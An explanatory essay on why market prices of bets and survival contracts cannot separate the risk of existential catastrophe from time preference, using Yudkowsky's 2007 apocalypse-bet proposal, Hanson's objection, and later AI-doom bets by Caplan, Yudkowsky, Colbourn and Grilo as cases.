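# Reading the probability of existential catastrophe from market prices, and the problem of time preference

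## Contracts, prices and why nobody can collect on extinction

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Most published estimates of its probability come from extrapolation, models or plain judgement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 such estimates across 13 kinds of hazard and found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion given without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

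A market price would be a different sort of evidence, because people who trade on a wrong probability lose money. Economists and forecasters have looked for ways to infer the risk from prices, but nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end, as they can on an election or a football match. People can trade promises that pay if the world survives, but the price of such a promise depends on both the chance of survival and how much the buyer would rather have the money now.

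### From a price to a probability

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, depending on whether a stated event happens. A "Yes" contract pays if it does and a "No" contract pays if it doesn't, so one of each is worth $1 in total once the result is known. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the standard reading that a Yes contract at 40 cents is meant to represent a 40% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% buys Yes for 40 cents and expects it to pay 50 cents on average. Someone who thinks it is 30% buys No for 60 cents and expects 70. The price moves until demand for Yes and No balances.

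Prediction markets have grown large. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading platforms, rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, then fell to $47 billion in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Most of the summer's trading was on sports. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on forecasting, pointed out in January 2026 that many of the questions that matter have long horizons or are hard to resolve.

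Reading a price of 40 cents as a 40% probability assumes, among other things, that the stakes are small. A 40% chance of $1 may be worth 40 cents to nearly anyone, but most people wouldn't pay $400,000 for a 40% chance of $1 million because they are risk averse, meaning that the loss would hurt them more than the gain would help.

Traders also disagree with each other, so it is unclear whose probability the price represents. The economist Charles Manski raised this problem in 2004 with a market of risk-neutral traders, who care only about average winnings and therefore stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer with $100 gets about 300 Yes contracts, while an opponent with $100 gets only about 150 No contracts at 67 cents. The market balances only if the No side has twice as many people. An observer learns only that two thirds of the traders put the chance below 33%, and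 the average belief across all traders could differ noticeably from 33%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with more cautious traders. Suppose an extra dollar matters less the richer a person is, in the particular way that economists call log utility. Such a trader buys this many contracts (a negative number means a bet on No):

wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

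The price at which purchases on the two sides balance is then the average belief, weighted by wealth. For other degrees of risk aversion, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs are moderately dispersed. The gap is widest for prices near $0 and $1, where many catastrophe questions would be priced.

Their model also assumes that the event changes a trader's wealth only through the bet, which is often untrue of real bets. A farmer who thinks hail is 10% likely might pay 15 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it hails, because the dollar would arrive when he needs it most. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) showed that the problem extends beyond markets, because the probabilities an investigator elicits from an expert can also depend on what else the expert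 has at stake in the event. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave money with no use.

A long wait for the payout also discourages trading. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and believes the true chance is 60%. If the result comes tomorrow, an expected profit of 10 cents is excellent. If it comes in five years, even a bond at 4% a year would earn more with less risk, so the trader doesn't buy the contract and the price stays wrong.

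The error has a direction, as Antweiler worked out in 2012. At a price of 20 cents, a Yes buyer ties up 20 cents and a No buyer ties up 80, so an edge of two cents is a 10% return for one and 2.5% for the other. A long wait drives off the No buyers first, and the price drifts up towards 50 cents. Near $1 the same mechanism pulls it down. Page and Clemen found the matching pattern in 2013, in more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets: likely events sold too cheaply and unlikely ones too dearly, and the bias was significant for events far in the future. (Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which eases the problem.)

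### Why an extinction contract is worth nothing

All of this assumes that someone will be there to pay and someone to collect. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that after an extinction, or some other extreme change, both the bettors and the currency may be gone.

A die makes the effect on prices easy to see. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a contract that pays $1 if the die lands on 4, 5 or 6, with the bet off and the stake returned if it lands on 1. The fair price is 60 cents and not 50, since three of the five rolls that count are winners. In general, the price of such a contract is the probability of the event given that the bet stands. If extinction is what cancels bets, every price on the market becomes a probability given survival. (Extinction does not return stakes, of course. The sum works for traders who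 bet with borrowed money, which they then never have to repay.)

A contract that pays out on extinction is worth zero, whether the true risk is one in a million or nine in ten, because the probability of extinction given no extinction is zero. Reselling the contract does not help much. A buyer might hope to sell it for more as alarm spreads, but the next buyer would also need to resell it, and the last holder would get nothing.

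According to *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, many catastrophes are survivable or would take time to reach extinction. It gives the example of a nuclear winter that sets off a cascade of failures. Markets might keep working for part of that time, so a contract that paid early enough would have some value. But its price would depend on the chance of collecting and spending the money in that time, so a contract on a slow catastrophe could have a higher price than one on a quick catastrophe that is much more likely.

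The LessWrong essay suggests that neither Polymarket nor Kalshi has a market on human extinction in large part because everyone could buy No, and nobody who was wrong would be alive to find out. Metaculus, a forecasting site that uses its own credits, does have an extinction question. It cannot pay out if humans go extinct, and Beard and colleagues note that it asks users to forecast "in good faith".

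A trader who buys No can still lose. One who pays 95 cents for it and then dies with everyone else has gone without 95 cents' worth of other things in the meantime. The most a trader should pay for No therefore depends on how likely they think extinction is, ranging from nothing if they are sure the world will end next year to nearly a dollar if they are sure it won't. This dependence makes a market estimate conceivable.

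### The price of a survival contract

The No side by itself is a survival contract. It promises a fixed sum at a future date and is worth something only if there are people left to pay and be paid. It covers every cause of extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing about a bet of his own on Econlib (2017), remarked that he will not be able to collect if the world ends, whatever the cause.

An ordinary platform is a poor place to create such a contract. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) explains that traders on decentralised markets like Polymarket often create contracts by locking up collateral and receiving a complete set, one contract for each outcome. If the Yes contract is worthless, the trader has locked up a dollar to get a No contract worth less than a dollar. A survival contract instead needs a seller who takes the buyer's money at the start, is free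 to spend it, and owes $1 at the end only if the world still exists, which can be an attractive trade for a pessimist.

What should the buyer pay? Write S for the survival probability, the chance that no existential catastrophe happens before the contract's date. Write D for the discount factor, what one dollar at that date is worth today, supposing the world survives to it. With probability S the buyer holds something worth D. With probability 1 − S the buyer holds something worth nothing. The average is S × D + (1 − S) × 0, and so:

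price = D × S

This leaves out the risk that the seller goes bankrupt or walks away, which would add a third factor to the product. Gebele and Matthes use the same form for event contracts in general, multiplying the probability of the event by a discount for the wait.

A contract that pays $1 in 20 years might sell for 50 cents today. At an interest rate r, the discount factor is 1 ÷ (1 + r)^20. Every row below is consistent with that price. The last column gives the hazard rate, assumed constant, which is the yearly chance of the catastrophe given that it has not happened yet.

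| Interest rate | Discount factor | Survival probability | Risk over 20 years | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.82 | 61% | 39% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 0.67 | 74% | 26% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 0.55 | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3.5% | 0.50 | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% |

So a price of 50 cents is consistent with both no risk of the world ending and a 50% chance of it. If the assumed interest rate is off by one percentage point, the estimated risk changes by 11 to 16 percentage points.

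With a constant hazard rate h and a date T years away, the price is ((1 − h) ÷ (1 + r))^T, which for small rates is close to e^(−(r + h)T). The price therefore determines only the sum of r and h, here about 3.5% a year, and not the value of each. Contracts of other lengths do not help as long as both rates are constant. A 10-year contract would sell for 71 cents and a 30-year one for 35, and both prices would imply the same r + h.

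### What goes by the name of time preference

To calculate S from the price, we need a value for D from another source. What D contains is usually called "time preference", but people use the phrase for several different things. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use that term only for the preference for immediate over delayed satisfaction, and use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence.

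Time preference here means pure impatience, which is wanting a thing sooner for reasons other than doubt about whether the later date will come. It is easy to confuse with expecting to get richer. A person who expects to be twice as wealthy in 20 years will get less out of an extra dollar then, and so values that future dollar less today, even without being impatient. Hope of a boom can therefore lower the price of a survival contract, just as fear of a disaster can.

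Investment returns can also make people prefer money sooner, separately from impatience. Someone who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years may believe that the $100, well invested, will grow to more than $200. If people could borrow and lend freely at one market rate, their choices between dated sums would reveal only that rate, not their impatience. But Frederick and colleagues collected studies that imply annual discount rates from −6% to infinity, and they point out that market returns cannot explain why a person with several thousand dollars in the bank at 4% would take $100 today over $150 in a year. A private bet between two people could therefore include almost any discount factor.

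The chance of one's own death also lowers the value of later money. John Rae, who founded the study of choices between present and future rewards in 1834, thought it explained why "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". It is a particular problem for a survival contract, because the bettor's own death affects the bettor much as extinction would. Fox notes that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet that either humanity or the bettor will be gone by then. A bettor with no heirs, no impatience and a 20% chance of dying within 20 years would pay at most 80 cents for the contract even if extinction were impossible. The problem is smaller for a contract that its holder can sell or bequeath.

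If the contract pays in ordinary dollars, expected inflation goes into D as well.

Gebele and Matthes tried to measure the discount directly, using Polymarket contracts whose outcomes were almost certain. They kept markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days running, dropped those that later reversed sharply, and took the highest prices at each distance from settlement. The remaining gap between those prices and $1 was mostly compensation for waiting. This compensation averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined "highest", and any remaining doubt about the outcomes would bias the figures upwards. The contracts were far shorter than 20 years, but if the same rates held for 20 years, a survival contract would sell for between 26 and 55 cents even with no risk of extinction.

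A safe bond does not supply the missing discount factor either. Robin Hanson, an economist, objected early on that too many things affect interest rates for anyone to disentangle them. A government bond due in 20 years also pays only if the world is still there, so it should sell for the same price as a survival contract from an equally reliable seller, whatever the risk of extinction. Dividing one price by the other then gives 1. The formula uses the discount factor for a world that is certain to survive, and nobody sells a bond with that guarantee.

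## Yudkowsky's 2007 apocalypse bet and Hanson's objection

On 9 August 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, published the proposal Hanson was answering, a design for a bet that would pay the pessimist before the world ended. Yudkowsky had just seen another online poll on the date of the Singularity, a hypothetical moment when machines smarter than people transform the world. He thought the poll was worthless and wondered whether a prediction market might be slightly better.

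### An ounce of gold a year

Suppose a pessimist expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and an optimist expects this in 2030. The optimist pays the pessimist one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value then, the pessimist pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. (*[SEQ RERUN] The Apocalypse Bet*, a later summary, gives the same terms in dollars.) If the pessimist is right, he receives ten ounces and repays nothing, and if the optimist is right, she pays ten ounces and gets back twenty.

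Yudkowsky wanted a market in such contracts. People who expected a late apocalypse would pay people who expected an early one until the early date had passed, and then the payments would reverse, with interest. The terms of these trades would reveal an expected date. If that date hovered around 2080, he wrote, he would pick up as much of the free money as he dared.

The "apocalypse" in this bet is broader than an existential catastrophe. The pessimist wins whenever gold or contracts stop mattering, and Yudkowsky said in the comments that he wanted to include Singularities that go well. He planned to ask participants for their reasons, since the bets could not distinguish one kind of apocalypse from another. Commenters pointed out that asteroid mining might make gold cheap without an apocalypse, and that some Singularities might make it extremely valuable.

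The contract works as a loan in which the borrower repays each ounce of gold with two ounces ten years later, so the yearly interest rate is 2^(1/10) − 1, or about 7.2%. An optimist who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, measured in gold, breaks even if the chance of surviving any ten-year period is 81%. The break-even chance is 67% if she could earn 3%, 50% if she could earn nothing, and 100% if she could earn 7.2%.

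The date inferred from such a market also depends on the interest rate. Suppose an optimist is sure when the world will end, and payments are spread evenly over each year. If she doesn't discount, she breaks even when the world ends at the start of 2025, because five years of double payments return her ten ounces. If she discounts at 5%, the world has to last until late 2027 for her to break even, and at 7.2% until 2030. An observer who doesn't know her discount rate could therefore misread her expected date by up to five years.

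One commenter noticed that the contract didn't need all these payment dates. Someone who firmly believes that the world will end on 1 April 2020 should be willing to sell a survival contract for almost nothing, promising to pay any amount on 2 April.

### Hanson's reply and Yudkowsky's concession

Hanson replied that all bets like this "will just recover interest rates". An interest rate is the rate at which people exchange resources on one date for resources on another. It reflects when people prefer to have resources and whether they think anyone will have to keep the promise to pay.

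Yudkowsky first responded that the market might still be interesting, because its participants would be thinking about the Singularity and might settle on a different interest rate from everyone else's. It would also let people openly challenge each other to bet on their opinions. He was uncomfortable taking an ordinary bank loan that he expected never to repay, unless the bank understood this. Another commenter saw no ethical problem, since a bank that expected deflation wouldn't warn its mortgage customers either.

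Hanson answered that large markets already revealed short-term interest rates, and that he would be interested in markets that revealed very long-term rates more explicitly. But he said that nobody could make the participants think about a particular topic, and that they would think about whatever seemed most relevant to the price.

A trader who knows nothing about AI but a lot about central banks could profit from any gap between the Singularity market's interest rate and the ordinary one. If the Singularity market paid 9% and equally safe loans elsewhere paid 5%, outsiders would lend in the Singularity market until the gap closed. The believers would end up with more debt, and the interest rate would hardly reflect their beliefs.

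Yudkowsky later agreed and added a note to the post saying that Hanson had pointed out why the idea wouldn't work. He also left a comment telling his past self to "accept it and move on". In *[link] Betting on bad futures*, a discussion thread about a similar proposal, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky calls Hanson's objection "a bit knockdown" and regrets not having just said "Oops".

The economist Garett Jones made that similar proposal on Econlib in 2012. He called it an "uninsurance policy" and expected the optimist to want about the normal rate of return plus a little extra, because to an optimist the deal is much like any other investment. This is close to Hanson's objection, although Jones presented it as an attraction. The economist Scott Sumner made the point again in 2017, in a comment on Econlib about a later bet: "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" Sumner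 allowed that such a bet could still be a worthwhile way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record.

### Why contracts of many lengths do not help

It is impossible to separate risk from impatience using survival contracts alone, even with a contract for every future year. Hanson therefore understated the problem when he called the two effects "very hard to disentangle".

Comparing contracts of different lengths is no help if the hazard rate and the discount rate are constant, but it might seem to help if they vary. Suppose a 10-year contract costs 70 cents and an 11-year contract costs 67. Dividing 67 by 70 isolates the eleventh year, and the answer is about 0.957. In general, if q is the ratio for a given year, h the hazard rate in that year and r the discount rate for that year, then:

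q = (1 − h) ÷ (1 + r)

This is one equation with two unknowns. For any hazard rate h below 100%, the discount rate r = (1 − h) ÷ q − 1 fits the price exactly. A contract for the twelfth year adds another equation, but also another hazard rate and another discount rate. So for any path of risk over time, some path of discounting produces the same prices.

For example, suppose that survival contracts for 10, 20 and 30 years cost 74, 41 and 30 cents. With continuous compounding, hazard and discount rates add, and the implied combined rates are 3% a year in the first decade, 6% in the second and 3% in the third. The higher rate makes the second decade look dangerous, but at least three explanations fit these prices.

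| Explanation | Discount rate by decade | Hazard rate by decade | Chance of surviving 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger in the second decade | 3%, 3%, 3% | 0%, 3%, 0% | 74% |
| No danger, but a boom in the second decade | 3%, 6%, 3% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Patient traders and constant danger, worst in the second decade | 1%, 1%, 1% | 2%, 5%, 2% | 41% |

If the discount rate never changes, these prices imply that the hazard rate is three percentage points higher in the second decade than in the others, although its level remains unknown. If we assume only that discount rates are never negative, the hazard rate can be at most 3%, 6% and 3% in the three decades. For Yudkowsky's gold contract, the same assumption caps the risk at 50% over ten years. But a bettor who expects gold to become more valuable may well have a negative discount rate in gold, in which case the cap no longer holds.

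The shape of the curve could also hint at an expected catastrophe. If promises to pay on 31 March sold for 90 cents and promises to pay on 2 April sold for 10 cents, impatience could still explain the prices in principle, but only if buyers minded those two days of delay more than all the decades before them. Traders who disagreed about the date of the catastrophe would be unlikely to produce such a sharp drop.

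A gentle slope is much more ambiguous. Psychologists often find that discount rates fall as the delay gets longer, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that any discount function that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 is mathematically a survival function whose hazard rate may change over time. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) recounts that Sozou derived the hyperbolic curve from risk alone in 1998. In his model the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and the person learns about it by surviving.

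Suppose traders think the hazard rate averages 3% a year but are very unsure of it, and their uncertainty follows an exponential distribution. Their chance of surviving T years is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.03 × T), which is 77% after 10 years, 53% after 30 and 25% after 100. If they were certain of 3%, the 100-year figure would be about 5%. Worlds with a high hazard rate mostly end early, so those that last a century mostly have a low one, and the implied yearly rate falls from 3% at the start to 0.75% after a century. A price curve with this shape could therefore come from traders who are unsure how dangerous the world is, or from traders who face no danger but discount the first years of waiting most heavily.

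Expectations about the reward's future value also affect the price of a bet, as expected inflation does when the bet is in dollars. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show that slower growth of a reward has the same effect on a decision to wait as faster discounting. Their paper, *Why wait?*, covers such decisions in biology, psychology and economics. In the gold bet, someone who expects gold to lose 2% of its buying power a year will behave like someone who is two percentage points more impatient, or who thinks the annual risk of catastrophe is two points higher.

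Contracts on other events do not solve the problem either. The price of a dollar in one possible future is the probability of that future multiplied by the stochastic discount factor, which is the weight that today's prices give to a dollar in that future. A price of 2 cents for a dollar in a year of war could mean a 2% chance of war and a weight of 1, or a 1% chance and a weight of 2. *Misspecified Recovery* (2014) shows more generally that a suitable change in the stochastic discount factor can offset any mistake about investors' beliefs, even when there is a price for every possible state of the world.

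*Misspecified Recovery* also considers restrictions that would identify the beliefs, such as risk-neutral pricing, which makes the weight for the next period the same in every state. Applied to extinction, this restriction absurdly implies a probability of zero, because a dollar in an extinct world has a price of zero but the same weight as a dollar in any other state.

### What would separate them

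The missing information has to come from outside the prices, for instance from a known discount rate that an observer could subtract. Lenders to companies do something similar when they compare a company's bonds with bonds that have almost no risk of default, or look at the price of insurance against the company's default. *Dirac Processes and Default Risk* (2015) gives the usual rule of thumb that the hazard rate equals the yearly cost of the insurance divided by the share of the money that lenders lose in a default. If insurance costs 3% a year and lenders would lose 60%, the hazard rate is 5%. This works because the insurer is still there after the company fails, whereas no insurer would be left after extinction.

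Estimates of the discount rate from other sources vary too widely to solve the problem. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. With estimates this far apart, no one could detect a hazard rate of 0.2% a year by subtracting the discount rate, even though that hazard rate would mean an 18% chance of extinction within a century.

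If two groups discount the future alike and differ only in their beliefs, the interest rates they demand could show the difference between their risk estimates without any estimate of the discount rate. If one group will lend for 20 years at 3% and the other demands 8%, the second group's estimate of the hazard rate is about five percentage points higher. If the first group puts the risk near zero, that difference is close to the second group's estimate.

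Yudkowsky's suggestion of a market for people who think about the Singularity comes close to this test. The organiser would have to keep outside lenders away and find a comparison group with the same impatience, which would be hard. Tannira and Bettencourt note that poorer people tend to discount more steeply than richer ones and that discounting follows a U shape over a lifetime, so the groups would need similar ages and incomes. They would also need similar expectations of growth, and people who expect AI to end the world may also expect it to make everyone rich first. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experiments vary how a reward grows separately from the hazard of losing it, which an experimenter can do with small rewards in a laboratory but not with the risk of extinction.

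### The bettor's own death

One commenter on the 2007 proposal imagined an old hedonist who expects to die within a few years and doesn't care what happens to his heirs. He would happily take the pessimist's side of the bet, spend the gold and default by dying. Another thought this effect would swamp the signal, because death is common and the end of the world is speculative.

Yudkowsky answered that the contract would have to bind the bettor's estate or descendants. The futurist Ray Kurzweil could then bet against Douglas Hofstadter, who had said that AI was more than a century away, and one estate would pay the other. (A commenter checked, and each man had two children.)

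Whether this works depends on how much the bettors care about those children. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a person who faces a constant yearly risk m of dying and a constant yearly risk M of human extinction, and who has no other reason to discount the future. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M) × (1 − m), so the two risks affect it in the same way.

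Someone who cares about a whole family line multiplies by (1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, this reduces to 1 − M. One member's death no longer affects the discount, since a descendant will enjoy the consumption instead, but extinction still counts in full because it leaves no descendants.

If the yearly risk is 1% for ordinary death and 0.2% for extinction, the selfish person discounts at about 1.2% a year. An observer who forgot about ordinary death would infer from that rate a 21% chance of extinction over 20 years, when the correct figure is 4%. The person who cares equally about descendants discounts at 0.2%, so the observer would infer the correct figure.

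This second case assumes that the family stays the same size. If it grows by just under 0.2% a year, the extra descendants almost exactly offset the extinction risk, and the discount rate falls to nearly zero. Growiec and Prettner also consider a bettor who values descendants only for the genes they carry. Since a child inherits about half of a parent's genes, births only partly offset deaths, and some of the personal risk stays in the discount rate. Binding the estate therefore removes the bettor's own death from the price only under fairly special assumptions about family size and altruism. Even in the best case, Growiec and Prettner stress, the price reflects the bettor's belief about the risk of extinction, which may be far from the true risk.

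### The believer who has spent everything

The other problem is that a sincere pessimist may be unable to repay. Someone who is sure the world will end before 2 April has no reason to save money for that day. A commenter in 2007 pointed out that such a person would be "judgment proof", meaning that a court could order repayment but there would be nothing to collect. Bankruptcy law might then cancel the debt. Collateral would protect the optimist, but if the pessimist has to lock up the money, he can't enjoy it before the end, which was his reason for betting.

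Jones's example shows roughly how far this default risk can move the price. He suggested that the pessimist receive $1 now and promise to repay $2 in 12 years with collateral, or maybe $4 without it. Those terms amount to interest rates of 5.9% and 12.2% a year. If both are fair, and the collateral makes repayment certain, the optimist thinks an unsecured pessimist has a 50% chance of paying. An observer who attributed the whole difference to fear of extinction would add about six percentage points to their estimate of the annual hazard rate.

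The chance of repayment also depends on the belief that the bet is supposed to measure. In the discussion thread on Jones's proposal, one commenter argued that Alice, who expects the world to end, will spend everything by the predicted date, and that Bob will foresee this and refuse to lend. Others replied that Alice could work off the debt afterwards, or offer her house as collateral and go on living in it. Another objected that expecting doom next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan. A stronger belief in doom makes Alice a worse borrower, so the most convinced pessimists may be unable to borrow, or may pay interest rates that mostly reflect their credit.

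An ordinary mortgage avoids some of this, because the lender doesn't need to know what the borrower believes. One of Jones's readers suggested that a pessimist buy remote rural land with a large balloon mortgage, on which the borrower pays only interest until the whole sum falls due, since nobody would collect the debt if society collapsed. The reader found it odd that survivalists are not deeply in debt, and wondered whether they were hedging their bets.

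## Prepaid bets on the end of the world, 2017 and 2026

Nearly ten years after he proposed the gold contract, Yudkowsky took the pessimist's side of a simpler bet, with one payment in each direction. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless nonaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals nobody managed to bring into line with human ones) ends the world before 1 January 2030. In a prepaid bet like this one, the optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist repays more later if the world survives.

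Much of the written agreement defines the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. Neither man's death by itself cancels the bet. Caplan's heirs can claim the money, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes over the debt if they inherit more than $200. Caplan said he would happily have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

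On 21 April 2026, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, with Greg Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" in the post), an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, the same date as in the first bet.

### The break-even rule

For each dollar he receives, the pessimist owes two dollars with probability S, the survival probability. If he discounts future money at a real rate of r a year and the debt falls due in T years, that promise costs him 2 × S ÷ (1 + r)^T today. He gains if the cost is less than the dollar in his hand, which means:

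S < ½ × (1 + r)^T

The optimist gains if S is above a threshold calculated the same way, but with her own discount rate. The table gives the smallest risk of catastrophe before 2030 at which the pessimist breaks even. "None" means that he at least breaks even when he is sure the world will survive.

| Real discount rate | 2017 bet (13 years) | 2026 bet (3.7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
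| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | none | 39% |
| 10% | none | 29% |
| 21% | none | none |

Even an observer who knew which row applied would learn only whether each bettor's estimate of the risk is above or below the break-even probability. If Colbourn discounts at 2% and is betting only for the money, he must put the risk above 46%, but his estimate could be 50% or 99%.

Two people who agree about the risk can also both gain from the bet if they discount the future at different rates. Suppose that in 2017 both thought there was a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2030. One who discounted at 2% would gain by paying the $100, because 25% is below her break-even probability of 35%. The other, who discounted at 5%, would gain by taking it, because 25% is above his break-even probability of 6%.

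Caplan considered his own bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", since at that rate he could have doubled his money by 2030 without Yudkowsky's help. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still vastly more likely than the catastrophe Yudkowsky feared. This is the same objection Hanson raised.

Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. *Loans are bets on doom*, a short essay, argues that financially it doesn't, and adds that the debt would stop mattering to the borrower in a utopia where nobody needs money, much as it would if the world ended. Under the 2017 agreement, Yudkowsky still owes $200 if everyone is alive and rich, but that sum would then be trivial to him, so hope of abundance could also make the bet attractive.

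### Why a shorter bet is more informative

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% lowers the pessimist's break-even risk by about nine percentage points in the 13-year bet and by two in the 3.7-year bet. Discounting compounds each year, so at any given discount rate, the break-even risk stays closer to 50% in a shorter bet.

This works only because Caplan kept the repayment at double the stake when he shortened the bet. The yearly return on his money rose from 5.5% to about 21%, and a few points of ordinary impatience explain a much smaller share of 21% than of 5.5%. If he had kept the old yearly return on the shorter bet, Colbourn would have owed about $305 for the $250. As in 2017, a discount rate of 2% would then have implied a hazard rate of 3.3% a year, and a discount rate of 5.5% would have implied none.

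The higher return makes the bet useless for detecting moderate fears. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% and discounts at 5% has no financial reason to accept Colbourn's terms, even though a 10% chance in under four years would be alarming.

Caplan called the 2026 bet a much better deal for himself than the original. He also argued that pessimists should see it as a worse deal for him, because AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. Both claims can be true if beliefs about the risk changed enough. But the two bets doubled the stake over very different periods, which suggests that nobody negotiated the terms to match anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

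LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists an extreme case. In 2012, Yudkowsky and the user MixedNuts bet $100 paid immediately against $200, adjusted for inflation, to be paid in 2112, on whether the Earth would still exist in its current form. Doubling over a century is a real return of 0.7% a year. Anyone who can earn more than that should want the $100, even if they are certain that the world will survive.

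The registry also lists a 2008 bet in which Yudkowsky received $10 and agreed to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world doesn't end. The bet has no closing date, and he keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such an AI, so the 100 to 1 odds reflect both the danger of the technology and the chance that someone builds it.

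### Colbourn's earlier bets

Colbourn had already made larger bets of the same kind. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes one in which Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice in January 2028. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo guessed that the risk of extinction was one in ten million a year.

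Grilo, the optimist, compared the bet with investing in global shares, which had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, €1 would become €1.20 over the 3.67 years of the bet. The bet would turn €1 into €2 if Colbourn paid in full, so Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment to match the return on shares, and expected 90%.

Since Grilo thought extinction before 2028 was almost impossible, nearly all of the missing 10% must reflect the risk that Colbourn would not pay. Someone in Grilo's position who trusted Colbourn completely but saw a 10% chance of extinction would have given the same 90%.

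*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), posted under a forum username, describes another arrangement Colbourn made in March 2025. The optimist gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to repay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion people are alive at the time, so a catastrophe that left half a billion survivors would also release him. The repayments total one and a half times the stake, but because part of the money is due early, the implied interest rate is about 21% a year, close to the rate in Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan.

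By the break-even rule, Colbourn could accept 21% without any fear of extinction if he expected to earn more than that on his own money. In the discussion under Grilo's post, he wrote that he expected his high-risk investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to return more than 200% over the period if the world survived. He also put the chance that he would not have to repay because of doom at 50%, so there is little doubt about his stated belief. But his acceptance of the terms adds almost no evidence of that belief beyond what he wrote.

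### Default, small stakes and publicity

The pessimist's own chance of defaulting also matters. If he expects to repay only half the time even when the world survives, the expected cost of his promise halves. At a discount rate of 2%, he then gains from either of Caplan's bets even if he sees no risk of catastrophe, provided he doesn't mind the damage to his reputation.

Ted Sanders, a reader of Caplan's 2017 post, thought the bet's value depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. Another reader expected Caplan to reassess Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the risks from AI became clearer.

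Large stakes make this worse. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house to pay, but he struggled to find a way to guarantee payment. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract with the house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. An escrow agent would have to hold the funds, and a contract secured with cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt in case the price crashed. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, but accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word. bruce also thought that legal enforceability was holding back such deals, and published the template partly for that reason.

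Small stakes avoid most of the problem, since a well-known person will probably pay $200 to protect his reputation. But he may also risk $200 for reasons unrelated to his beliefs. Silas Barta, another of Caplan's readers, objected that the sums were so trivial relative to the bettors' income over 13 years that the bet was a cheap way to signal sincerity.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a match between a human Go champion and the program AlphaGo and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his. He therefore asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, to "exploit" Caplan's winning streak. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part, but allowed that people might draw conclusions from the fact that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he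 could reasonably ask for.

Colbourn's purpose was more practical. He wanted to show how serious he was, and he said that persuading even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did would count as a win. He also thought that money given to PauseAI immediately would do far more good than twice as much given in 2028. This very high discount rate comes from his belief about AI, but not through the survival probability in the formula. A campaigner who put the risk at 5%, but thought only the next two years of campaigning could reduce it, might be just as eager for early money.

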